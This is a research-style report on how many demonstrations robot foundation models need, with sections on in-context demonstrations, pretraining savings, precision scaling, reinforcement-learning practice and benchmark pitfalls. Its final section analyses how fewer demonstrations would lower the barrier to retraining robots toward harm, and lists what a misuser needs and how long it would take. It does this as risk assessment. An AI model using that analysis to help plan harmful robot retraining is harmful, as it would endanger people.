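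Outsiders can't check any of this yet. Skild AI released no weights or paper and offered no online access to the model, according to *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026).

### Showing a task instead of describing it

A zero-shot robot works only from an instruction, which leaves out many details. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of putting away groceries. The instruction doesn't specify where the milk goes, which way the labels face, or that the owner likes the jars pushed to one side of the fridge. A single demonstration shows all of this, as well as how to hold and move things. Paxton points out that people who want to repair a dryer look for a video rather than an encyclopedia article.

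On this view, the first demonstration makes a bigger difference than the second because it shows the robot which task to do. Later demonstrations mostly help it do the task more reliably.

Skild AI ran the most direct test of Paxton's argument. It trained pairs of models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. The models in each pair had the same data, design and computing power, but one took a written instruction and the other a demonstration.

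| Success per step | Written instruction | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours of training | 53% | 43% |
| Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of training | 9% | 66% |

Written instructions worked better when the model had little training data and the tasks were familiar. Skild AI suggests that a demonstration contains so much detail that a model trained on few examples learns the wrong things from it. With more data, demonstrations overtook instructions on familiar tasks too, and the difference on unseen tasks became very large. The 9% and 66% come from two models, so they aren't strictly S(0) and S(1) for one model, but they are the closest published figures to a real version of the invented mug example. A large robot model can do poorly on an unfamiliar task when given a written instruction and fairly well when given one demonstration.

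The 9% may understate how well language instructions can work. Skild AI doesn't say how detailed its instructions were. π0.7 couldn't load an air fryer when told to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. If Skild AI gave its language model one sentence for a job with many steps, step-by-step instructions would have closed some of the 57-point gap. They would help less with a movement like flipping a pancake, which is hard to put into words.

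Paxton also thinks that robot models, unlike language models, often need specific training before they can learn from a video prompt. S1 fits that view. GEN-1.5 is an exception if its developers' account is right. Its less targeted training may be one reason its prompts are limited to short tasks.

### One demonstration against hundreds

To find how many demonstrations the language-prompted model needed to match S1, Skild AI also fine-tuned it on between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of unseen tasks. The model reached S1's 66% after roughly 380 demonstrations, a number the company estimated from the measured points on either side. It reached 86% after 2,000. At Fang and colleagues' pace for teleoperation, 380 demonstrations would take 19 hours.

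The number of fine-tuning demonstrations that one demonstration in the prompt can replace is specific to this comparison. GEN-1.5 averaged 83% with about 50 demonstrations of its own, simpler tasks, so a different model fine-tuned on different tasks might have matched S1 with far fewer demonstrations. The number also applies only to reaching 66%, because one demonstration in the prompt can't match the 86% that fine-tuning eventually reached.

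All these figures are success rates per step. When S1 failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that the test could continue. Without that help, errors would accumulate as in DeepMind's long jobs, and a robot that succeeds at each step 66% of the time would finish a ten-step job in fewer than 2% of attempts. S1 often tries again after a mistake, but the ten-minute videos must still show either tasks it did much better on than average or some of its better runs.

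One video covers more than the exact scene it shows. S1 performed almost as well after Skild AI moved the objects by 30 centimetres and turned them by 45 degrees, and then replaced them with others that had the same uses. Its performance fell significantly only when the new arrangement required the opposite arm to do half of the actions. S1 also used a cup to water a plant when the watering can in the video was missing. A user would therefore need another video when the task requires a different plan, but probably not each time someone moves an object.

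Skild AI says that a robust policy for a moderately complex task takes tens to hundreds of hours of task data under the usual method, whereas Generalist AI's GEN-1 reached 99% on its selected tasks with one hour. Folding the same kind of box 200 times may be easier than the tasks Skild AI is describing. Each company also has a product to sell, and Skild AI's looks better the more data fine-tuning needs.

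## Controlled studies: how much pretraining cuts the demonstrations needed

Several research groups have varied a robot model's pretraining while keeping most other things the same, which companies rarely do between releases. In the studies that counted demonstrations, pretraining typically cut the number needed by a factor of two to ten. The reductions were largest in unfamiliar surroundings and after pretraining on many different tasks.

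### Human video and fewer robot demonstrations

The most direct measurement is in Open-HumanWAM, from November 2026. Ma and colleagues pretrained copies of one world-action model design on 0, 500 or 5,000 hours of first-person human video and records of hand movements. They then fine-tuned each copy on 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations of each of the 50 simulated tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. Each success rate comes from 2,500 attempts, so chance shifts it by about two percentage points either way.

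With 10 demonstrations per task, success in the scene used for the demonstrations was 34.5% without human video, 44.2% with 500 hours of it and 50.1% with 5,000 hours. Without human video, 50 demonstrations gave about 69.5%. Interpolation between the two results without video suggests that the model would have needed roughly 16 demonstrations to match the 500-hour model and 20 to match the 5,000-hour model. So 5,000 hours of video about halved N(50%).

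The saving was much larger when the researchers changed the background and the table surface. In these scenes, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better with 5 demonstrations than a model without video did with 50, a more than tenfold saving. But success rates were low, with a model pretrained on 100 hours of video reaching only 25.2% after 50 demonstrations, and the model without video presumably did worse. At somewhat higher success rates, the 5,000-hour model reached 42.0% with 25 demonstrations, compared with 37.9% for the 500-hour model with 50.

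All the robot demonstrations had the same plain background, so recording more of them taught the model little about how a task looks elsewhere. The human video covered many rooms and surfaces. The tenfold reduction in demonstrations therefore applies mostly to performing the task in new places, and it would probably shrink if the robot demonstrations also came from several places.

Two details of the set-up make these numbers look better than they would for someone teaching a robot a single task. Every copy of the model, including the one trained without human video, started from Wan2.2, a pretrained video-generating model with 5 billion parameters. Each copy also learned all 50 tasks together, so five demonstrations per task gave it 250 on the same simulated robot, while a user with one new task would have only five.

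The saving also depends on the model's design. Ma and colleagues built a second version that predicts the future video before choosing its actions. With 50 demonstrations per task and no human video, it succeeded 87.9% of the time in the familiar scene, and adding up to 50,000 hours of human video made almost no difference. With new backgrounds, 50,000 hours raised success from 29.2% to 73.2%. Human video may therefore add little for a robot that has 50 demonstrations per task and always works in one controlled place.

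The researchers confirmed the pattern on a real two-armed robot, using 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel and tidying a desk. Pretraining on human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5%. When they changed the tablecloth or the lighting, pretraining raised success from 2.5% to 67.5%. Each average covers only 40 trials, but a 65-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

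Video helped much less without the hand movements. A copy trained only to predict 1,000 hours of video stayed at about 13% with new backgrounds, however long it trained. Another copy that also predicted the hand movements in half of that video reached 40.4%. Large collections of ordinary video may therefore save few demonstrations until someone extracts the movements from them. With the movements included, 1,000 hours of human data produced better results than 5,000 hours of robot recordings.

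### Savings from pretraining on other kitchen tasks

In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) measured how much pretraining on some kitchen tasks helps a model learn others. They ran the experiments mainly in simulation with GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA. They pretrained it on 300 tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each, plus a large set of synthetic demonstrations of 60 short tasks. Then they fine-tuned it on 50 target tasks, 34 of which were also in the pretraining data. The model, the fine-tuning data and the tests were the same with and without this pretraining.

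| Demonstrations of each target task | Success without kitchen pretraining | Success with kitchen pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| 150 | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| 500 | 43.7% | 51.1% |

The pretrained model did about as well with 50 demonstrations as the other model did with 150, and nearly as well with 150 as the other did with 500. Nasiriany and colleagues describe this as a roughly threefold reduction in demonstrations. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros et al., 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, similarly reports that pretrained policies learned new tasks with three to five times less data. It used almost 1,700 hours of robot data for pretraining and included tests on real robots.

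A constant threefold saving would cut a task from 300 demonstrations to 100, but further pretraining would not reduce that number. If the saving instead grows with the amount or variety of pretraining data, each new generation of models could need fewer demonstrations than the last.

*RoboCasa365* contains some evidence that the reduction in demonstrations grows. The researchers repeated the experiment with different pretraining data, and 16 of the target tasks were multi-step jobs that appeared in none of that data. The last column below gives an estimate of how many demonstrations the model without kitchen pretraining would have needed, interpolated from its results.

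| Kitchen pretraining data | Success on unseen jobs with 50 demonstrations each | Demonstrations needed without kitchen pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 50 |
| 50 tasks, human demonstrations | 23.8% | About 120 |
| 300 tasks, human demonstrations | 32.3% | About 410 |
| 300 tasks, plus synthetic demonstrations | 22.7% | About 110 |

Pretraining on 50 tasks cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about two, and pretraining on 300 cut it by about eight. The 300-task dataset was also about six times as big, so the comparison can't separate the effect of task variety from that of data quantity.

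Adding the synthetic demonstrations removed most of the benefit. A program had generated 10,000 of them for each of 60 short tasks by adapting the human demonstrations. Nasiriany and colleagues say the quality of the synthetic demonstrations varied. These demonstrations may also have biased the model towards short tasks at the expense of longer jobs. The model with four times as many additional hours of pretraining data needed more demonstrations of a new job.

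Pretraining barely raised zero-shot success on the 16 jobs. With the human data alone, the model succeeded in 4.4% of attempts in the kitchens it had trained in. With the synthetic data as well, it succeeded in 0.2% of attempts in new kitchens. In this benchmark, N(q) fell severalfold while S(0) stayed close to zero.

### Variety and quantity

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained single-task policies on real demonstrations, varying the number of environments and objects. Success in new environments rose roughly as a power law with both. Further demonstrations in the same environment soon added little. Their advice about where to record demonstrations applies even without broad pretraining on other robot tasks.

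Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about pretraining in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They pretrained three copies of GO-1, a generalist policy that learns from the AgiBot World dataset, on equal amounts of data. They then fine-tuned all three on the same demonstrations and tested them on four real-robot tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

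| Which tenth of AgiBot World | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|
| All recordings from a tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| All recordings from the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings from every task | 0.46 |

The second copy scored 0.10 lower than the third, even though more of its recordings included skills that the tests required (71%, compared with 59%). This agrees with the π0.7 experiment on varied data and suggests that variety can matter more than relevance. Each score averages 120 trials, and the difference is large enough to take seriously, though four tasks are a small sample.

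Ma and colleagues found the same with human video in simulation. They assembled two 100-hour collections, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288. The lines they fitted to their results imply that performance with new backgrounds was about eight percentage points higher with the more varied collection.

Once the data contained the full range of tasks, GO-1's performance rose with the number of pretraining recordings according to a power law. Shi and colleagues also improved GO-1 without adding data. People demonstrate the same movement at different speeds, which makes it harder for a policy to predict where the arm should be a moment later. The researchers added a model of the speed so that the policy could learn the path separately. This raised performance by 15%, as much as they would have expected from 2.5 times the pretraining data. If a new generation of models needs fewer demonstrations,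 part of the reason could therefore be better use of the same recordings.

### Zero-shot success on 100 tasks

The studies described so far measured how well a robot learns from new demonstrations. In *GE-Act 2.0* (September 2026), the robotics company AgiBot instead measured how zero-shot success changes as training data grows. It tested a world-action model on 100 short real-robot tasks, running each task ten times for every combination of robot and dataset.

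| Data in the final training stage | Success on the G1-OP robot | Success on the G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The number of tasks with at least one success rose from 39 to 76 on the G1-OP and from 24 to 72 on the G2-90D. This is a lenient count, because a robot that succeeds once in ten attempts is not much use. The count also depends on luck, since a robot with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

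The hours in the table cover only the last stage of training. AgiBot had already used 39,000 hours of video to train the part of the model that predicts images, and 32,000 hours of robot recordings to train the part that chooses movements. All four versions started from those parts, so the 300-hour version was trained on far more than 300 hours of data.

AgiBot also didn't give the four versions the same amount of computing. It trained each one until it had gone through its data once or the computing budget ran out, so the versions with larger datasets probably got more training. On the G1-OP, the last sixfold increase in data added 17 percentage points, while the earlier 17-fold increase added only 10. The larger final gain might come from the extra data, the extra training or both.

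"Zero-shot" in these tests means that the rooms, lighting and individual objects were new, but the kinds of movement were in the training data. By AgiBot's count, wiping had 824 hours of training data and succeeded 76.7% of the time on the G1-OP. Sweeping, which uses similar movements, had 65 hours and succeeded 3.3% of the time. Working a zip had 16 hours and failed in all 240 trials across both robots and all four versions.

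Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as many hours of data went with about seven times the odds of success, for example a success rate of 44% rather than 10%. Some skills are harder than others, so this doesn't prove that another 150 hours of zips would produce the same gain. But the gap between wiping and sweeping suggests that competence at one skill carries over to others less than one might hope. It also suggests that a robot's repertoire depends heavily on what people have recorded, even when training is broad, which bears on the dispute over π0.7 and the air fryer.

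Skills carried over better between robots. The G2-90D supplied less than 2% of the final-stage data but gained almost 18 percentage points. Its success rate at flipping objects rose from zero to 20%, with only 1.2 hours of recordings of that skill from the G2-90D itself.

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller real-robot test with a model called HumanWAM-Goal. When they added 45,938 hours of human data to the same 14,618 hours of robot data, success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 tasks for which the model had no fine-tuning demonstrations. The robot received an instruction and a picture of the finished task, taken from a recorded demonstration, so the test was slightly easier than working from words alone.

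On the harder half of the tasks, the first 15,901 hours of human data raised success from 8% to 18%, but using all the human data raised it only to 19%. Success reached 27% with the same total data when the researchers changed the training so that half the examples came from robots. A large amount of human data can apparently keep the model from learning what it needs to control the robot.

### Data size, model size and prediction error

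*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) contains one of the few experiments that vary the amount of training data and the number of parameters separately. Xiaomi's researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter VLA on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. They also trained versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours. They measured each model's prediction error on recordings it had not trained on.

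More data and more parameters both reduced error, but data reduced it more. On the two smallest datasets, the model began to memorise the recordings, and its error on new ones started to rise. The researchers conclude that a few billion parameters may already be enough for the data they have. The comparison somewhat favours data, because they varied data by a factor of eight and parameters by only a factor of four.

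GEN-0's smallest models had stopped improving with more data, so adding parameters may help most when a model is too small for its dataset. Xiaomi's full collection exceeds 100,000 hours, so models larger than 10 billion parameters could be worth training on it even if they added little at 20,000 hours.

These experiments measured prediction error, which can fall without the robot completing more tasks. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, with a movement of −1, or on the right, with a movement of +1, and demonstrators choose each side half the time. A policy that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 every time and drives into the obstacle. A policy that picks a side at random always gets past, but its squared error is 0 when it matches the demonstrator and 4 when it doesn't, for an average of 2.

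A prediction test also gives the model the recorded images at every step, no matter how bad its previous prediction was. On a real robot, a small mistake changes the next camera image, and the model may soon be in a situation that no demonstrator recorded.

Lower error often comes with higher task success. According to Ma and colleagues, the earlier study HumanScale found that error on real-robot recordings fell steadily as human video increased. Ma and colleagues then measured task completion in simulation and found that it improved too. Xiaomi's researchers report that their better pretrained models also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar rooms. But the relationship depends on which error is measured. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, two models predicted video about equally well, yet one succeeded 52.2% of the time with new backgrounds and the other 43.2%. The more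 successful model had learned from hand movements in a consistent coordinate system, and it predicted movements with lower error.

### Pretraining counted as extra demonstrations

Language-model researchers have a formula for how much task data pretraining can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more code a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same prediction error. When code was scarce, the results followed

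D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

Here D_F is the amount of code used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of extra code that would have helped as much as pretraining did. The constant k depends on the kinds of data. For English text and Python, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38, so ten times as many parameters made D_T 2.4 times as large, while ten times as much fine-tuning code made it only 1.5 times as large.

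The saving factor is (D_F + D_T) / D_F. Because α is well below 1, D_T grows much more slowly than D_F, so the factor shrinks as task data increases. Pretraining therefore helps someone with a few demonstrations much more than someone with many. The saving would stay at three times, regardless of the number of demonstrations, only if α were 1.

The averages from *RoboCasa365* allow a rough comparison, again by interpolating between the results without kitchen pretraining.

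| Demonstrations used after pretraining | Equivalent number without it | Extra demonstrations that pretraining was worth | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 184 | About 134 | 3.7 times |
| 150 | About 413 | About 263 | 2.8 times |

As in the language experiments, the proportional saving shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, but it shrank more slowly. Tripling the demonstrations about doubled the number that pretraining replaced, which corresponds to an α of about 0.6. With an α of 0.18, that number would have risen by only about a fifth. Two interpolated points can't establish a law, and the robot figures measure completed tasks while the language figures measure prediction error. But the robot figures do suggest that "about three times" is an approximation that holds only over a limited range.

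The formula has no term for the amount or variety of pretraining data, which most of the robot studies changed. In *RoboCasa365*, going from 50 pretraining tasks to 300 affected the saving more than tripling the demonstrations did. The formula also can't describe zero-shot performance. If D_F is zero, D_T is zero as well, which implies that pretraining wouldn't help a robot without any demonstrations. But GE-Act 2.0 succeeded in 44% of its trials on the G1-OP with no demonstrations.

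Robot researchers have barely tested the model-size part of the formula. The RT-2 comparison of model sizes measured zero-shot success, and Xiaomi's measured prediction error. Ma et al. and Nasiriany et al. counted demonstrations, but each used only one model size. Fine-tuning Xiaomi's three model sizes on 5, 10, 25 and 50 demonstrations of the same unseen tasks would give a first estimate of β for robots.

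## Precision, reliability and independent tests: where demonstrations are still needed

In the controlled studies, pretraining typically cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of two to ten. Those studies mostly tested everyday tasks at moderate success rates. Tight tolerances and near-perfect reliability can multiply the number needed by hundreds or more, which would far outweigh that reduction. Independent testers have also found that open models not tuned for the task remain weak at using tools, handling cloth and lining things up precisely.

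### What precision costs

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation to measure how many more demonstrations a policy needs when a task requires more precision. A robot arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, stack one slender block on another, or roll a ball through a target. The researchers varied how much error each task allowed, for example by reducing the gap between peg and hole from 10 mm to 4 mm. The policies had no earlier training on other robot tasks.

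For a given success rate, the number of demonstrations N followed

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n.

Here P is the tolerance in millimetres, and m, n and c are constants fitted to the results. (The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but its two sets of constants agree only in base 2.) Unlike a power law, this law has no single exponent, because the same percentage cut in tolerance takes a larger percentage increase in demonstrations as the tolerance shrinks. At 50% success on the peg task, cutting the tolerance by 1% takes about 1% more demonstrations at 10 mm, 4% more at 5 mm and 9% more at 4 mm.

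The number of demonstrations needed, N, grows without limit as the tolerance tightens towards c. The fitted value of c is 2.35 mm for the peg, 2.75 mm for the blocks and 20.3 mm for the ball. In all three tasks, a tolerance ten times tighter than the loosest one tested is below c, so under this law no number of demonstrations would be enough.

| Gap around the peg | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
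|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | About 430 | About 2,300 |
| 7 mm | About 710 | About 12,000 |
| 5 mm | About 1,900 | About 300,000 |
| 4 mm | About 7,300 | About 29 million |
| 1 mm | No finite number | No finite number |

The largest numbers in the table aren't reliable, because the researchers mention only training sets of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. They also tested no gap below 4 mm, so the limit is an extrapolation from five tolerances, with one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size. The evidence for the steep rise between 10 mm and 5 mm is stronger.

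The limit depends on the whole system. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 mm. When only the objects' positions varied, and not their sizes or angles, it fell to 1.00 mm. Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a script that lined the peg up twice at the entrance to the hole, which made the next action hard for the policy to predict. A more direct script succeeded only about half the time with a 5 mm gap, compared with 98% for the original, but its successful attempts were better training data. None of these changes made a 1 mm gap achievable.

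Conventional industrial robots achieve high precision without demonstrations because engineers calculate the robots' movements from exact models of the robots and their surroundings. The law therefore describes a limit on learning by imitation rather than on robots in general.

### Why the last few per cent cost most

Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly the failure rate fell with more demonstrations at each tolerance. It was roughly proportional to N^−0.72 with a 10 mm gap, N^−0.35 with 5 mm and N^−0.19 with 4 mm, where N is the number of demonstrations. Cutting failures to a tenth would take about 25 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm, 700 times at 5 mm and 180,000 times at 4 mm.

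The last failures tend to come from situations that are also rare in the recordings. Suppose the peg catches on the edge of the hole in one demonstration out of 500. Recording 20 examples of this would take 10,000 demonstrations, nearly all of which would show things the policy can already do. Consistent with this, DeepMind expects the last 4% of failures in its factory trial to be difficult to remove.

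### What video misses about force

Many precise tasks depend on force, which is hard to see. If a stiff part moves 1 mm for every 100 newtons, a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, moves it 0.1 mm. In an image 256 pixels wide that shows half a metre of table, each pixel covers about 2 mm, so a firm push looks the same as a light touch. Fingers also often hide the point of contact, and an object can start to slip before the movement is visible.

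Teleoperated demonstrations contain some indirect information about force. If the operator tells the gripper to go 5 mm below a surface and the gripper stops at the surface, the difference between the two positions indicates how hard it is pressing. A video of a person's hand doesn't include this information. Soft materials are easier because they visibly bend or spread, and robots have handled some of them surprisingly well without a sense of touch.

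### The Robot Olympics

Robotics writer Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges that he thought existing methods could not handle. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt to complete them by fine-tuning a model based on π0.6. Its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. They completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second hardest in the other two. In those two categories, the hardest task was physically impossible for the robot, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it could peel an orange only with a tool.

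Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and about eight for the sock. The average success rate was 52%, or 72% with partial credit. If each recording lasted a minute, nine hours would contain 540 demonstrations. GEN-1.5 averaged 59% on jars, zips and other short tasks after one demonstration of each. Physical Intelligence doesn't report results with less data, so hundreds of demonstrations may be more than the robot needed. Still, these results are some of the best evidence from real robots that difficult tasks need far more than one demonstration, even with a strong pretrained model.

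The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. It never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so robot pretraining was essential. The post doesn't show how much the hours of task data added, because it gives no results for the robot model before fine-tuning.

### Practice in place of more demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can improve reliability without further demonstrations, because a robot that practises soon encounters the situations it handles badly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a version of π0.6. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task. The robot then attempted the task many times, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator took over briefly to correct a mistake.

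A second network learned to estimate how many time steps remained before the robot would succeed. The researchers used it to score each stretch of movement:

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken.

Suppose the estimate falls from 400 to 330 while the robot takes 50 steps. The advantage is +20, because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot fumbles and the estimate rises to 420 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −70. The researchers labelled movements as positive if their advantage passed a threshold and negative otherwise, but counted every human correction as positive. They then retrained the policy on all of the data and had it produce positive movements. As with π0.7's quality labels, the model could learn from bad attempts without copying them.

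| Task | Practice over two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts without corrections | Over 90% success, and 50% more items an hour |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 attempts alone, 720 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, and twice as many boxes an hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 1,200 attempts without corrections | 97% success |

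Practice also roughly halved failures at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the number of these tasks the robot completed per hour. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Varied laundry was the only task with a final success rate below 90%.

In these experiments, the robots still needed the first demonstrations, and practice replaced only the later ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little and mostly refine what they already do. A robot that never succeeds at a task would have few useful attempts to learn from. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, 1,920 practice attempts at box assembly could take up to 320 hours of robot time, and people still have to judge the results and reset the scene. After this practice, the robot still failed about one time in ten.

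### Tests by outside researchers

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) was the largest real-robot comparison of open policies at the time. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which one they preferred. The study covered seven policies, 612 paired comparisons and 4,284 attempts.

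All seven policies had trained on DROID, so their training covered this type of robot arm, but nobody had tuned them for the evaluators' tasks. They performed well under different lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. They were fairly good at picking things up, pushing them and opening or closing simple things. They were much worse at using tools, handling cloth, lining objects up precisely and following instructions with several steps, and they sometimes froze.

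The strongest RoboArena policy, a version of π0 called π0-FAST-DROID, often picked up the right object and tried again after a missed grasp. But it couldn't keep an eraser pressed against a whiteboard and had trouble fitting an espresso machine's coffee holder into a grinder. The robot that Amin and colleagues trained also had to fit the holder into a grinder whenever it made espresso, and it completed the whole job more than 90% of the time. It had been trained with demonstrations and practice of this task, whereas the RoboArena policy was given only an instruction.

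RoboArena isn't entirely independent, because Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine are authors of both papers. But the blind comparisons make favouritism difficult, and most of the evaluators worked elsewhere.

More recent tests in simulation give success rates. On NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, whose rankings agree closely with RoboArena's, π0-FAST succeeded 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4% of the time on the three groups of tasks. It ranked only 18th, so newer policies do better, although NVIDIA enters its own models in the test. Wizwand's *Open on MolmoSpace* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists four open policies on another benchmark. The best, a version of π0.5, succeeded 22.7% of the time.

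Independent tests have problems too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies that have had few trials. The article also reports that most tasks in RoboArena and RoboLab involve picking things up and putting them down, so these tests include relatively few of the tasks that are hardest for robots.

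### How developers' own figures can mislead

A company can choose which tasks to report. Suppose its robot has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of 20 tasks, and the company runs ten trials of each. There is a 61% chance that the robot will succeed nine or ten times on at least one task. If the company publishes only that task, the result will be accurate but unrepresentative. The Robot Olympics avoided this problem because an outsider chose the tasks, which may partly explain why its 52% result is lower than many of the company's other results.

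Small, fixed sets of tasks can mislead even when nobody picks the best results. Atreya and colleagues compared RoboArena with a standard 17-task test that Pertsch, Finn, Levine and others used in an earlier paper. The standard test was much worse than RoboArena at predicting how the policies ranked across all the evaluators' tasks.

Partial credit raises scores most for the weakest policies. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* (2026) reports scores with and without partial credit for three policies on a set of tabletop tasks. It doesn't specify whether the policies had first trained on those tasks.

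| Policy | Success rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 9% | 20.2 |
| π0.5 | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| DM0 | 37.3% | 49.1 |

π0's score more than doubles with partial credit, while DM0's rises by about a third. On one of these tasks, Wizwand's *Watering Potted Plant on RoboChallenge Table30 ARX5* (2026) gives DM0 a score of 33.5, although it never succeeded. There is a good reason to use partial credit, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains: it distinguishes policies that make progress from those that make none. But someone who wants the plant watered needs the success rate.

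Overlap with the training data is harder to detect, as the dispute over π0.7's air fryer showed. Suppose 8 of 20 "unseen" tasks have close matches in the training data. If the robot succeeds at those 90% of the time and at the other 12 only 30% of the time, its reported average is 54%, nearly twice its success rate on the new tasks. Outside evaluators help by choosing tasks after training has finished, so a developer can't collect data for them in advance, but a task they choose may still happen to be in the training data.

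### Whether the limits move with scale

People who expect demonstrations to become unnecessary can point to many limits that robots have already overcome. RT-2 was poor at wiping, but π0.7 could wipe unfamiliar objects from an instruction alone. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, and using a key or turning a sock to require many-fingered hands, but the robots used only cameras and simple grippers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as admitting, "I was wrong on all those counts".

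Independent tests also support this view. π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as π0 on both RoboChallenge and MolmoSpaces, the simulated benchmark on which it scored 22.7%. The two models are about the same size, so the gains probably come from better data and training. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned both π0.5 and π0.6 and found that π0.6 packed warehouse orders more successfully. Adding pretraining data from Ultra, a company that deploys order-packing robots, made the robot faster still, so some of the improvement came from recordings of similar work.

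Model size can matter too. In Xu and colleagues' ball-rolling experiment, the original network's performance stayed poor and didn't improve predictably with more data, while a larger network followed the scaling law closely. As with GEN-0's smallest models, extra demonstrations helped little until the network was big enough to learn from them.

However, moving a limit doesn't necessarily reduce the number of demonstrations needed to near zero. Pretraining raised success on the Robot Olympics tasks from zero to 52%, but only when combined with hours of new recordings. For the peg, better cameras and cleaner demonstrations lowered the limit on precision, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining would lower it too. If pretraining only divides the number of demonstrations needed by a constant, it improves precision only slightly. By their law, if a robot has enough demonstrations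 to reach 90% success at a 5 mm gap, a tenfold reduction in the number needed would let it reach the same success rate at a gap of about 4.4 mm.

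## What fewer demonstrations would change for retraining a robot toward harm

Robot developers have little reason to record harmful tasks, so anyone who wanted to teach a model such a task would probably have to record the demonstrations themselves. This takes less work as models need fewer demonstrations, but a misuser needs other things too. Some harmful tasks involve no new movements, so having to record demonstrations was never an obstacle to them.

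### The case for relying on the data barrier

Someone who retrains a robot has to obtain a robot and the right objects, set up the scene, perform the task repeatedly, and test the result on hardware that can break. They can't simply copy or generate the training data, as they could for a chatbot.

Harmful retraining is harder when the task depends on force. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports that such tasks often require custom hardware, skilled demonstration and complex control. Recordings therefore differ so much between set-ups that the paper described large-scale collection as intractable at the time.

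Needing many demonstrations is a useful barrier even if it doesn't stop everyone. A well-funded group could record 5,000 demonstrations, but six weeks of work would deter many people who act alone or on impulse and give other people more time to notice. The barrier also applies to open-weight models, whose developers can't withdraw access or screen requests after someone has downloaded them.

### What a misuser needs

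| Requirement | Effect of needing fewer demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or access to the model | None |
| A suitable robot | Less recording time on it, but still necessary |
| Demonstrations of the task | Large reduction |
| Skill | Less practice at steering a robot, but similar skill in setting it up and testing it |

A robot for light work at a table is no longer very expensive. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives a list price of $2,999 for each of the arms in a recent safety test, or about $6,000 for a pair. Arms like these are fixed in place and can't do heavy work, so their price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can walk around a building.

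The benefit of needing fewer demonstrations shrinks as the number falls. If N is the number of demonstrations, t the time for each one, and F the time for everything else, then

total time = F + N × t.

Suppose that t is three minutes, as in Fang and colleagues' teleoperation, and that setting up, training and testing take 40 hours.

| Demonstrations | Recording time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 hours | 140 hours |
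| 100 | 5 hours | 45 hours |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 40.5 hours |

Cutting the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 100 removes about two thirds of the work, but cutting it further to 10 removes only a tenth of what is left. The 40 hours are an invented figure, but preparing the scene also took longer than recording the video in Skild AI's plant-potting test.

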